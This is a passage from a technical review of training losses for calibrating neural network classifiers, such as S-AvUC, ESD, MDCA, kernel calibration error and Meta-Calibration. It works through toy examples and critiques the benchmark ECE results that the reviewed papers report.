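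S-AvUC drops r and 1 − r altogether and lets every prediction be certain and uncertain by degrees. It first divides the entropy by its maximum, log K, to get a normalised entropy h* between 0 and 1. Karandikar and colleagues wanted a soft uncertainty t that rises with h*, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and that can be made as close to a hard threshold as one likes. They chose

t = logistic( (1/T) × log[ h*(1 − κ) / ((1 − h*)κ) ] ).

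The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, where the odds of x are x/(1 − x):

odds of t = (odds of h* / odds of κ)^(1/T).

The soft threshold κ is the normalised entropy at which t is one half. T sets how sharp the threshold is and, again, is unrelated to temperature scaling. As T approaches 0, t becomes a step function at κ. With κ = 0.5 and T = 1, t equals h*.

In a two-class problem, a κ of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.89. In the toy batch, h* is 0.47 for the predictions at 0.9 and 0.88 for those at 0.7. With this κ, t equals h* at T = 1. At T = 0.1, t is 0.22 for the predictions at 0.9 and almost exactly 1 for those at 0.7.

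Each prediction then has a certain part and an uncertain part:

- certain part: (1 − t) × (1 − tanh h)
- uncertain part: t × tanh h

A correct prediction adds its certain part to AC and its uncertain part to AU, while an incorrect one adds them to IC and IU. The loss is still the same function of these four sums. Correctness now only determines which sums a prediction adds to, and the two factors in each part rise or fall together as entropy changes, so the gradient always makes correct predictions more certain and incorrect ones less certain.

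Karandikar's group tuned κ instead of estimating it from the first epochs. *Confidence Calibration for Intent Detection via Hyperspherical Space and Rebalanced Accuracy-Uncertainty Loss* (2022) modified AvUC to optimise correct and incorrect predictions separately. It used this loss for intent detection, the task of classifying what a user wants from a message.

### A calibrated model can have the higher loss

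Suppose that a two-class network cannot tell its inputs apart, and that the class it predicts is right 70% of the time. It has to give every input the same confidence. A confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, and 0.99 is badly overconfident. With κ = 0.5 and T = 1, S-AvUC comes out as follows:

| Quantity | r = 0.7 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, h | 0.611 | 0.056 |
| Soft uncertainty, t = h / log 2 | 0.881 | 0.081 |
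| tanh h | 0.545 | 0.056 |
| Certain part, (1 − t)(1 − tanh h) | 0.054 | 0.868 |
| Uncertain part, t × tanh h | 0.480 | 0.005 |
| Wanted: 0.7 × certain + 0.3 × uncertain | 0.182 | 0.609 |
| Unwanted: 0.7 × uncertain + 0.3 × certain | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| Loss, log(1 + unwanted / wanted) | 1.08 | 0.36 |

The calibrated model has three times the loss of the overconfident one, even though its ECE is 0 and the other model's is 0.29. NLL ranks the two correctly, at 0.61 for the calibrated model and 1.39 for the overconfident one.

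The choice of κ and T is not to blame. Let s be the certain part divided by the sum of the two parts. In this example the loss is

−log(0.3 + 0.4s),

which is lowest at s = 1, complete certainty. Changing κ or T changes the value of s at a given confidence, but s still rises with confidence. The unwanted share is 0.7 − 0.4s, which has the same form as the expected absolute error of a forecast p for an event with probability 0.7. It is minimised in the same way, by overstating. For any accuracy above one half, the best confidence under S-AvUC alone is 1. For any accuracy below one half, which is possible with three or more classes, it is the lowest confidence available, 1/K.

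S-AvUC does not measure calibration, because it never compares confidence with the frequency of correct answers. It rewards a network for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Even when the inputs carry no information for telling them apart, the loss still rewards the network for moving its confidence toward an extreme.

Adding a primary loss reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it. If the network in the example trains on NLL plus β times S-AvUC, the confidence that minimizes the combined loss is about 0.74 for β = 0.1 and 0.88 for β = 0.5, compared with a calibrated confidence of 0.7.

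Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that AvUC and S-AvUC sort predictions into categories without measuring how far off each one is, so that a slightly overconfident mistake is penalized as much as a severe one. This is true of AvU with whole-number counts, but not of the soft losses, whose terms vary with confidence. AvUC penalizes the more severe mistake less, which is worse than penalizing both equally. With the settings above, S-AvUC penalizes the more severe mistake more, adding 0.36 to IC for a mistake at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.87 for one at 0.99.

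Their own loss measures distances instead. It lowers the confidence of wrong predictions that are above a fixed threshold to that threshold, and raises the confidence of correct predictions that are below it to the same value. Further terms adjust the entropy, but they vanish with two classes because confidence then determines the entropy. In the example above, the loss would be lowest with every prediction exactly at the threshold, whatever the accuracy, so measuring distances does not by itself make the loss a measure of calibration.

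### How S-AvUC can still lower ECE

The table compares the derivatives of S-AvUC on the toy batch, again with κ = 0.5 and T = 1, with those of NLL averaged over the batch. This gives a first idea of how S-AvUC acts alongside a primary loss.

| Prediction | NLL | S-AvUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, right | −0.11 | −1.30 |
| 0.9, wrong | +1.00 | +1.17 |
| 0.7, right | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| 0.7, wrong | +0.33 | +0.46 |

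In every row, the two losses push confidence in the same direction, but they differ in how hard they push wrong predictions relative to right ones. At 0.9, NLL pushes wrong predictions nine times as hard as right ones, so the pushes balance when nine in ten predictions are right. S-AvUC pushes both about equally hard. Only three of the five predictions at 0.9 are right, so NLL lowers their mean confidence, while S-AvUC raises it and makes the group more overconfident. At 0.7, where the group is underconfident, both losses raise the mean.

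The effect of S-AvUC on a group of similar predictions depends on the rest of the batch. Let V be the wanted share of the batch, (AC + IU) / (AC + AU + IC + IU). Differentiating the loss shows that a group becomes more certain if its accuracy is above a threshold and less certain if it is below. The threshold is a weighted average of V and 1 − V, with all the weight on V for nearly certain predictions and some on 1 − V for more uncertain ones.

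In a batch with V = 0.9, a group of nearly certain predictions becomes more certain if 95% of them are right and less certain if 85% are. For very uncertain predictions, the accuracy threshold can be far below one half, so a group that is right 60% of the time may well become more certain.

This helps explain why S-AvUC works well with focal loss, which tends to leave a network underconfident. Many moderately confident predictions are right, and S-AvUC raises their confidence. Karandikar and colleagues found that adding S-AvUC to focal loss cut ECE from 4.66% to 1.57% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.45% to 1.58% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, their plot of accuracy against confidence lay above the diagonal for focal loss alone and close to it once they added S-AvUC.

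Results were less consistent when S-AvUC was added to NLL, which left the networks overconfident. ECE fell from 9.10% to 6.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.81% to 2.26% on ImageNet, but rose from 5.59% to 5.87% on CIFAR-10. S-AvUC can also reduce ECE here because it lowers the confidence of nearly certain predictions that are right less often than V. But V depends on the whole batch rather than on those predictions alone, so nothing in the loss makes their confidence stop falling when it matches their accuracy.

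Tuning probably explains much of the remaining gain. Karandikar's group chose the hyperparameters with the lowest ECE among those that lost less than 1% of accuracy. With β, κ and T all free, such a search can find values at which S-AvUC roughly cancels the bias of the primary loss, much as tuning β does for weighted MMCE. If so, the gains should shrink when the hyperparameters are tuned for something other than ECE. When Horowitz and Gal tuned on NLL and used smaller batches, S-AvUC gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy alone in only 5 of 11 settings.

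## Measures that need less tuning or cover every class

SB-ECE and MMCE measure calibration only for the probability of the predicted class, and both have settings to tune, such as the number of bins or the kernel width. Later measures drop these settings, cover the other classes, or do both but make a cruder comparison.

### Three strengths of calibration

The condition used so far is top-label calibration. Class-wise calibration applies the same test to each class separately, so among the inputs for which a network gives class c probability p, a fraction p must belong to class c. Whole-vector calibration, also called canonical or strong calibration, requires that among inputs with the same output vector, the class frequencies equal that vector.

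Suppose a network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for classes A, B and C on every input, while the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It predicts A with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0, yet its probability for B is three times too high and for C three times too low. Widmann and colleagues show why this matters with tumour grades 1 to 4. The outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both have a confidence of 0.5, but the total probability of grades 3 and 4 is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second, which may call for a different treatment.

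Class-wise calibration would catch this error, but it misses others. The network below gives six outputs equally often:

| Output (A, B, C) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.0, 0.6) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.0, 0.4, 0.6) |

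Two of the six output vectors give class A a probability of 0.6. A's actual frequency is 0.7 for one and 0.5 for the other, which averages to 0.6. The same cancellation happens for every class and every value, so the network passes the class-wise and top-label tests even though all six vectors are wrong.

### ESD: no bins and no bandwidth

Yoon, Tee and colleagues, in *ESD*, replaced bins with running totals. For a threshold α, their measure adds up the residuals of all predictions with a confidence of at most α:

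D(α) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1(rⱼ ≤ α)(aⱼ − rⱼ).

In a calibrated classifier, D(α) averages zero at every threshold. The expected squared difference (ESD) takes each prediction's confidence rᵢ as the threshold in turn and averages D(rᵢ)². In the toy batch, D is 0.05 at 0.7 and −0.1 at 0.9, so ESD is 0.00625. With unlimited data, ESD is zero only if the classifier is calibrated.

Multiplying out the squares shows that ESD is squared MMCE with a kernel that defines the similarity of two predictions as the share of the batch whose confidence is at least as high as both of theirs. The kernel depends only on the batch, so the user has no width to choose. But it gives the most confident predictions the least weight. ESD would be 0.0225 if the predictions at 0.7 were overconfident by 0.3 and those at 0.9 were calibrated, but half that if the same error were at 0.9 instead.

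Sampling noise inflates the squares, so ESD subtracts an estimate of the noise from each one. The result is unbiased for any batch size, but it can be negative, as it is on the toy batch (−0.0125).

Without this correction, the derivative with respect to rⱼ is −2/n² times the sum of D(rᵢ) over all predictions with rᵢ ≥ rⱼ, which is +0.005 at 0.7 and +0.010 at 0.9. As with hard bins, right and wrong predictions get the same gradient, and the first step lowers confidence even in the underconfident group, although later steps would undo this. The gradient also omits the jump in the loss when two predictions swap ranks. The paper argues that an unbiased estimate must have an unbiased gradient, but that argument fails for a loss with jumps.

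ESD worked despite the jumps. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs. All three losses used examples held out from the NLL.

| Dataset | NLL | NLL, then TS | MMCE | SB-ECE | ESD | ESD, then TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.49 | 1.89 | 4.92 | 4.86 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 | 5.74 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 13.6 | 4.85 |
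| ImageNet100 | 10.3 | 2.51 | 3.83 | 4.28 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| SNLI (text) | 4.20 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ANLI (text) | 35.9 | 4.16 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 28.8 | 3.49 |

ESD had the lowest ECE of the three losses on every dataset, though its lead over MMCE on CIFAR-100 is within the noise. It lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Temperature scaling alone calibrated the networks far better than ESD alone on CIFAR-100 and ANLI, where they were most overconfident.

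The saving in tuning is smaller than the label "tuning-free" suggests, because the weight β still has to be tuned. Yoon and colleagues tried 14 values of β for every loss, then only four kernel widths for MMCE and four values of T for SB-ECE.

They also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with hard-binned ECE, which lowered its ECE from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512, but only to 18.1% with batches of 256 and 21.0% with batches of 128. Batch size therefore seems to matter more than the bins' discontinuity when training with hard bins. ESD's results on CIFAR-10 and SNLI changed little between batches of 128 and 512.

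### MDCA: one bin for each class

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, dropped bins by putting the whole batch into one. Let qᵢ꜀ be the probability that the network gives to class c on input i, and let yᵢ꜀ be 1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise. Their loss, the multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy (MDCA), is

MDCA = (1/K) Σ꜀ |(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ꜀ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ꜀|.

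The MDCA loss compares each class's average predicted probability with the fraction of the batch labelled as that class, which amounts to a class-wise ECE with a single bin. It needs no argmax, its only setting is its weight β, and it takes only n × K additions for n inputs and K classes. Its derivative with respect to qᵢ꜀, the predicted probability of class c for input i, is +1/(Kn) if the batch average for class c is too high and −1/(Kn) if it is too low, regardless of input i's label.

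MDCA can miss large calibration errors because it uses a single bin for each class. For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a network is always 99% confident but right only 70% of the time on each class. Its average probability for each class is 0.5, which matches the class's frequency, so with unlimited data its MDCA is zero, while its ECE is 0.29.

Random batches partly make up for this. When the long-run averages agree, the expected squared gap for a class is that class's Brier score divided by the batch size. With batches of 128, MDCA averages about 0.038 for this network and 0.032 for a calibrated one that reports 70% confidence. This small difference shrinks as batches grow, which may be why Hebbalaguppe and colleagues needed weights of 1 to 25 and got their best calibration with batches of 64 or 128. They attribute the batch-size effect to the poorer generalisation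 of networks trained with large batches.

Class-wise error here is the average of the binned ECEs of the individual classes. Adding MDCA to NLL or to focal loss lowered this error in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and lowered ordinary ECE in eight. But much of the improvement over NLL alone came from focal loss. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 9.32% with NLL, 8.95% with NLL plus MDCA, 2.29% with focal loss and 0.72% with focal loss plus MDCA.

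Focal loss with MDCA had a lower class-wise error than temperature scaling of an NLL-trained network on CIFAR-10 (0.0029 against 0.0033) and on house numbers (0.0015 against 0.0042), but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (0.0016 against 0.0015). In the paper's table for CIFAR-10 with imbalanced classes, label smoothing and MMCE both had lower class-wise errors than the paper's method at the most extreme imbalance, although the text says the method had the lowest at every degree of imbalance.

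### A kernel error for whole vectors

To extend MMCE to whole vectors, Widmann and colleagues replaced the residual a − r with the vector y − q, where y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Their kernel calibration error (KCE) is defined by

KCE² = E[(y − q)ᵀ k(q, q′) (y′ − q′)],

where (q, y) and (q′, y′) are two independent predictions with their labels. The kernel k returns a K × K matrix whose entries weight each pairing of an error on one class with an error on another. The simplest choice is an ordinary kernel times the identity matrix, which pairs errors only within the same class. For the network that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average residual is (0, −0.2, 0.2). With a kernel that is 1 for equal outputs, KCE² is 0.08, while MMCE is 0.

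MMCE is the special case in which the only question is whether the prediction is right. Shorten the output to (r, 1 − r) and the label to (a, 1 − a). The residual is then (a − r) × (1, −1). If the matrix kernel is half of k(r, r′) times the identity, the product inside the expectation becomes

½ k(r, r′) × 2(a − r)(a′ − r′) = (a − r)(a′ − r′) k(r, r′),

and its expectation is squared MMCE.

KCE's gradient has the same two parts as MMCE's, one from the residuals and one from the kernel. In the vector version, y comes straight from the data, so backpropagation no longer has to treat a correctness value that changes during training as if it were fixed. Widmann's group used KCE only to test trained models, but it is fast enough to use in training. Comparing all pairs among 1,000 predictions with 1,000 classes took about 0.1 seconds. The user still has to choose the kernel's width.

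### Calibration as distribution matching

*Calibration by Distribution Matching*, by Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, turned this idea into a family of training losses. Imagine drawing a label ŷ at random from the network's output. The network is calibrated if ŷ and the true label y have the same distribution once some other quantity is known:

| Strength | What must match | Given |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | Whether ŷ is the predicted class, and whether y is | The confidence r |
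| Class-wise | Whether ŷ is class c, and whether y is | The probability of c, for each c |
| Whole vector | ŷ and y | The output vector q |

The loss is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the distance between two distributions. If z is the quantity in the last column, each pair of predictions i and j contributes

k((yᵢ, zᵢ), (yⱼ, zⱼ)) + Σ꜀ Σ_d qᵢ꜀ qⱼ_d k((c, zᵢ), (d, zⱼ)) − 2 Σ꜀ qᵢ꜀ k((c, zᵢ), (yⱼ, zⱼ)).

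The loss sums over classes instead of using random draws, so it is differentiable in the probabilities. If the kernel multiplies a similarity of z by 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones, the whole-vector row gives KCE with the identity matrix, and the top-label row gives squared MMCE up to a constant factor. Other label kernels can give more weight to errors that would change a particular decision.

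Averaging over pairs of different predictions makes the estimate unbiased. Computing it with a general label kernel takes time proportional to n²K². Training took about 1.3 times as long per epoch on five small tabular datasets. The user still has to choose the kernel's width and β, and Marx and colleagues searched 100 configurations for each loss and dataset.

Compared with cross-entropy alone, MMCE and a Dirichlet-kernel loss, their loss had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, on all five datasets. The gains were large only on the two smallest datasets. On 569 breast-cancer cases, ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.052, but the average entropy of the outputs was 0.006. That implies an average confidence above 99.5%, but accuracy was only 95.8%, so the loss turned an underconfident network into an overconfident one. On the three larger datasets, it lowered ECE by 0.002 to 0.024. After temperature scaling,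 it still had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, on four of the five datasets.

### The Dirichlet-kernel estimator

Popordanoska and colleagues estimate whole-vector calibration error directly. For each output qⱼ, they estimate the class frequencies from the labels of similar outputs and take the distance between the two:

CEᵖ = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖ Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(qⱼ; qᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(qⱼ; qᵢ) − qⱼ ‖ₚᵖ.

The kernel is the density at qⱼ of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters qᵢ/h + 1, where h is the bandwidth. A Dirichlet distribution covers exactly the set of valid probability vectors, so the kernel puts no weight on impossible outputs. It peaks at qᵢ and falls off exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from qᵢ to qⱼ, divided by h. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) gives the logarithm of the kernel. This is the form to program, because the kernel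 uses the gamma function and libraries such as PyTorch supply only the logarithm of that function.

One part of the gradient moves each output towards the label frequencies estimated around it. A second part comes from the kernel weights, because moving an output also changes how much its label counts in its neighbours' estimates. A prediction's own label affects the gradient for that prediction only through this second part.

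With p = 1 and a vanishing bandwidth, the six-output network above has an error of 0.2. A positive bandwidth blends neighbouring outputs, so at h = 0.1 the error would be 0.064 even if all six vectors were correct and the data were unlimited. The estimate is consistent only if the bandwidth shrinks as the data grow. The paper uses the bandwidth that best predicts left-out outputs. Its separate correction reduces the finite-sample bias from order 1/n to order 1/n², but does not remove the blending. Comparing all pairs in a batch added 1% to 4% to training time on CIFAR-10.

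An identity in the paper exposes a cost of calibration losses in general. For two classes, let C be the true frequency behind each output. Then, up to a constant,

squared error + λ × calibration error = (1 + λ) × (squared error + λ/(1 + λ) × E[C²]).

E[C²] is large when the outputs separate the classes well, so adding a calibration penalty to squared error is the same as adding a penalty on informative outputs.

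This did little visible harm in the experiments. On two medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, with four networks each, adding the estimator to cross-entropy lowered the whole-vector error in 11 of 12 cases and lowered accuracy in two. For one network on skin lesions, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.366. Applying temperature scaling to the cross-entropy networks raised the error in 11 of 12 cases.

That last result deserves caution because the experiment scored every model with the estimator used as the training loss. Blending may also penalise temperature scaling, since it distorts spread-out outputs more than outputs close to 0 and 1. But a single temperature can do little to fix errors that differ between classes.

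### Smooth calibration error and other recent work

Recent theory has focused on smooth calibration error. This is the largest average of (a − r) h(r) over the batch that a function h can give when its values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. On the toy batch, the h that gives the largest average is −1 at 0.9 and −0.8 at 0.7, and the error is 0.11. Błasiok and colleagues judge a calibration measure by whether it tracks the distance from a model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. Smooth calibration error does, as does MMCE with a Laplacian kernel.

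The smooth calibration error bounds how much a gentle post-hoc correction can reduce the squared error. The largest reduction from adding such an h to the outputs is at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice the smooth calibration error. On the toy batch, the best correction lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.7 unchanged, which reduces the squared error by 0.04.

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) uses this link to show that some models need no calibration loss. For two-class models trained on squared error plus λ times the squared size of the model, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where e is how far training stopped short of the optimum. The bound holds because a gentle correction that lowered the squared error by more than the penalty allows would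 produce a model better than the optimum, which is impossible.

The argument works only if the corrected model belongs to the same family. Fujisawa and Futami proved that this holds for Laplacian-kernel models with a single input variable, which covers post-hoc recalibration, but not for those with several inputs, where they obtained a weaker guarantee. These theorems concern kernel models rather than deep networks, and the bound for new data grows with the complexity of the model family.

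Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, argued that ECE and earlier kernel errors depend on how a model's outputs are spread as well as on how miscalibrated they are. Their conditional kernel calibration error compares two estimated maps from outputs to class frequencies, one fitted to the true labels and one to the network's own probabilities. They proposed it for ranking trained models. It is differentiable, so it could in principle serve as a loss, but it requires inverting an n × n matrix and choosing a bandwidth and a regularisation strength.

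## When the training set has no calibration error left to learn from

A calibration loss can correct only the errors that appear in the training batch. Large networks often classify nearly every training image correctly with a confidence close to 1, so they are almost perfectly calibrated on those images. The same confidence is too high on new images, but the loss doesn't measure this error because it is computed only on training images.

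Karandikar and colleagues measured ECE (in per cent) on training and test images for networks trained without a calibration term.

| Dataset | Primary loss | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 0.45 | 6.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 9.18 | 4.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error | 2.49 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.05 | 2.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 7.13 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 9.82 | 6.53 |
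| ImageNet | NLL | 4.34 | 3.35 |

With NLL, test ECE was 15 times training ECE on CIFAR-100 and 50 times on CIFAR-10. ImageNet showed no such gap.

The small calibration error that remains on the training set also pushes confidence in the wrong direction. If every training prediction is right, every bin counts as underconfident, so a loss based on ECE raises confidence further, as NLL does. MMCE does the same, which is why Kumar and colleagues concede that it cannot prevent overfitting at 100% training accuracy. Their weighted version lowers confidence only in batches that contain a mistake. If all predictions share one confidence above 0.5, the derivative of the weighted loss with respect to that confidence is +2 in those batches and −1 in the others. With batches of 128, the weighted loss therefore raises confidence on average once training accuracy passes about 99.7%.

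Focal loss leaves considerable calibration error on the training set because it keeps confidence well below 1 even on images that the network classifies correctly. A calibration loss then corrects this underconfidence by raising confidence, but removing all of the training calibration error would overshoot. If the CIFAR-100 network is underconfident throughout, raising every confidence by 9.18 points to remove that error would turn a test underconfidence of 4.21 points into an overconfidence of about 5. The correction has to stop partway, and the weight β, which controls how far it goes, has to be tuned on held-out images.

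### Interleaved training

For the two memorised cases, Karandikar's group split the training set into a large part and a held-out part. In each epoch, they first minimised NLL on the large part, then minimised SB-ECE or S-AvUC on the held-out part. The network never trains with NLL on the held-out images, so it makes ordinary mistakes on them and the calibration loss has real overconfidence to correct.

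The held-out images don't stay entirely new, though, because the calibration loss uses their labels in every epoch. The network cannot learn the right classes from this loss, but it might learn to assign low confidence to specific held-out images.

Interleaved SB-ECE lowered test ECE from 9.10% to 6.86% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 5.59% to 5.84% on CIFAR-10. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they use squared gaps.) Temperature scaling of the plain NLL networks gave lower ECE than the interleaved loss on both datasets, with 5.36% on CIFAR-100 and 1.95% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods gave 3.18% on CIFAR-100, better than either alone, but accuracy fell by one point. On CIFAR-10 the combination gave 2.28%, worse than temperature scaling alone.

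Karandikar and colleagues recommend interleaving if it lowers ECE on a separate calibration set. If there is no such set, they recommend it when training ECE is suspiciously low, for example below 1%. Alternatively, they suggest switching to a primary loss that does not overfit in this way, such as focal loss.

### Tuning label smoothing on held-out images

Bohdal and colleagues gave the held-out images a smaller job. In their method, Meta-Calibration, cross-entropy alone trains the network's weights, and DECE, their differentiable version of ECE, tunes the amount of label smoothing as training proceeds. They trained on 80% of the original training data, used 10% for DECE and kept 10% for choosing the final checkpoint. Each step has three parts:

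1. Smooth the labels of a training batch by the current amount, ω, and update the weights with cross-entropy.
2. Compute DECE on a held-out batch with the updated weights.
3. Differentiate this DECE with respect to ω, and change ω to lower it.

The third part works because the updated weights depend on the smoothed labels. If w is the weights before the update, w′ the weights after it, L the cross-entropy and α the learning rate, the chain rule gives

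∂DECE/∂ω = −α × ∇DECE(w′) · ∂∇L(w, ω)/∂ω.

The last factor is easiest to understand in terms of the logits. For K classes, increasing ω by a small amount δ raises the derivative of L with respect to the true class's logit by (1 − 1/K)δ and lowers the derivative with respect to each other logit by δ/K. The update then widens the gap between the true class's logit and the others by less. If the held-out predictions are overconfident, this smaller gap lowers DECE, so ω goes up.

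To save time, this calculation simulates the update for only the last layer. One version of the method learns a single ω and another learns one per class. Even the second fits only 100 numbers on CIFAR-100, far too few to memorise 5,000 held-out images.

The table compares this use of held-out images with adding a calibration loss directly to training. It gives test ECE in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | SB-ECE added to the training loss | SB-ECE tunes smoothing | DECE tunes smoothing | Cross-entropy, then TS |
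|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.23 | 3.15 | 1.80 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8.79 | 5.64 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 5.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 12.56 | 12.04 | 4.26 | 3.31 | 2.51 |

SB-ECE worked much better on held-out images than on training images in all four cases. The choice of calibration measure mattered less. When Bohdal et al. tuned the smoothing with ordinary cross-entropy on the held-out images, ResNet-18 had an ECE of 1.54% on CIFAR-10 and 4.66% on CIFAR-100. These reductions in ECE were 94% and 77% as large as those DECE gave.

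MMCE failed in the same role, with ECEs of 37.7% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. If the errors came from underconfidence, mean confidence was about 57% and 50% respectively. One would expect confidence this low from weighted MMCE, the version used in the paper's other experiments, because no primary loss opposed its pull towards 0.5 here.

Meta-Calibration raised ResNet-18's test error on CIFAR-100 from 22.85% to 24.04%, probably in part because the network trained on fewer images. Retraining on the full set with the final smoothing values lowered the error to 23.06% but raised ECE to 6.37%. The learned smoothing on CIFAR-100 starts high and falls during training, so a fixed value cannot replace it. Meta-Calibration also increased the training time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 2.8 hours to 10.1.

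Using the held-out images for temperature scaling would have worked about as well. Across ten combinations of dataset and network, a plain network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Meta-Calibration with per-class smoothing in six, and a slightly lower average (2.5% against 2.8%). Because temperature scaling works poorly when the inputs change after deployment, Bohdal and colleagues do not treat it as their main competitor. Their own method can be prepared for such changes by corrupting the held-out images during training, which reduced average ECE on 22 unseen combinations of corruption and severity from 13.8% to 9.4%. But one could also fit a temperature on corrupted images, with almost no extra computation.

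### A slower last layer instead of a calibration loss

In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the whole network on cross-entropy alone, without a calibration loss, but give the last layer a lower learning rate than the rest (1/20 to 1/100 as high in their main image experiments). They describe this as a game in which the last layer, acting as the calibrator, moves first and anticipates how the other layers will respond. In practice, all layers minimise the same loss on the same batches, so one backward pass is enough. The loss therefore has the same minima as in ordinary training, and the slower last layer can change only the path training takes towards them and where it stops.

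A low learning rate for the last layer might help because confidence rises as that layer's weights grow. The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. On CIFAR-100, the last layer's rate starts at 0.00001 and falls tenfold every 10 epochs, with about 186 steps each, so a weight can move by only about 0.02 during training. Confidence can still rise further if the earlier layers enlarge the features they pass to the last one.

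The table compares a 101-layer ResNet trained in this way with one trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, slow last layer | NLL, ordinary | NLL, ordinary then TS | NLL, slow last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 89.9% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 70.5% | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 |

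The large gain on CIFAR-100 is hard to attribute to the slow last layer because the learning rate schedules also differed. The ordinary networks used a fixed rate of 0.0001, whereas the networks with a slow last layer started at a tuned rate of 0.001 and cut it tenfold every 10 epochs. That schedule nearly stops training after about 40 epochs, which leaves little time to memorise the training data, and it may also explain the higher accuracy. A fairer baseline would use the same schedule with one rate for all layers.

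Temperature scaling also did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-100, leaving an ECE of 18.9%, compared with 8.0% for the slow last layer. In experiments by Karandikar's and Bohdal's groups, it left an ECE of between 2.5% and 5.5% on the same dataset. The fit may have stopped before reaching the best temperature.

The method still needs held-out images, although Kalampalikis and colleagues present it as needing no calibration data. They chose the checkpoint and the two learning rates on a validation set, which they also used to fit the temperatures. The method is most convenient when one network does many tasks. On CelebA, a set of portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the slow last layer gave an average NLL of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for 40 separately fitted temperatures.

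### Gradients that oppose each other

Even if the training batch contains calibration error, reducing it can increase the primary loss. The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small gradient step on either loss then raises the other. A weighted sum of the losses applies the same weight β at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, first posted in 2025, replaced the sum with a projection. Their aim was calibration on unfamiliar kinds of images. They remove fine detail from 5% of the training images in each epoch, so that the network relies more on shapes. This tends to make it underconfident on ordinary images, and they use SB-ECE on unfiltered training images to limit the damage. If g is the gradient of the primary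 loss (a variant of focal loss) and c the gradient of SB-ECE, the update follows

- g, if g · c ≥ 0
- g − (g · c / |c|²) c, if g · c < 0.

Suppose g = (3, 1) and c = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1 and |c|² is 5, so the corrected gradient is g + c/5 = (2.8, 1.4). Its inner product with c is zero, so a small step no longer raises SB-ECE, to first order. The correction depends on the direction of c but not its length, so the rule needs no β. When the inner product of g and c is positive, the calibration loss doesn't affect the update.

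Zhang and colleagues switched on the filtering and the projection at epoch 200 of 350 and tracked how often the gradients conflicted. The conflict rate and the test ECE both fell until epoch 250, when the learning rate dropped. After that the conflict rate rose markedly, but ECE stayed low. They conclude that the network was sharpening its predictions and that the projection kept it from becoming overconfident.

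The ablation suggests that the projection instead mainly prevents underconfidence. For a 50-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 11.54% with filtering alone and 0.65% with the projection added. According to the paper, filtering causes underconfidence, so most of the miscalibration that the projection prevented here was probably of that kind.

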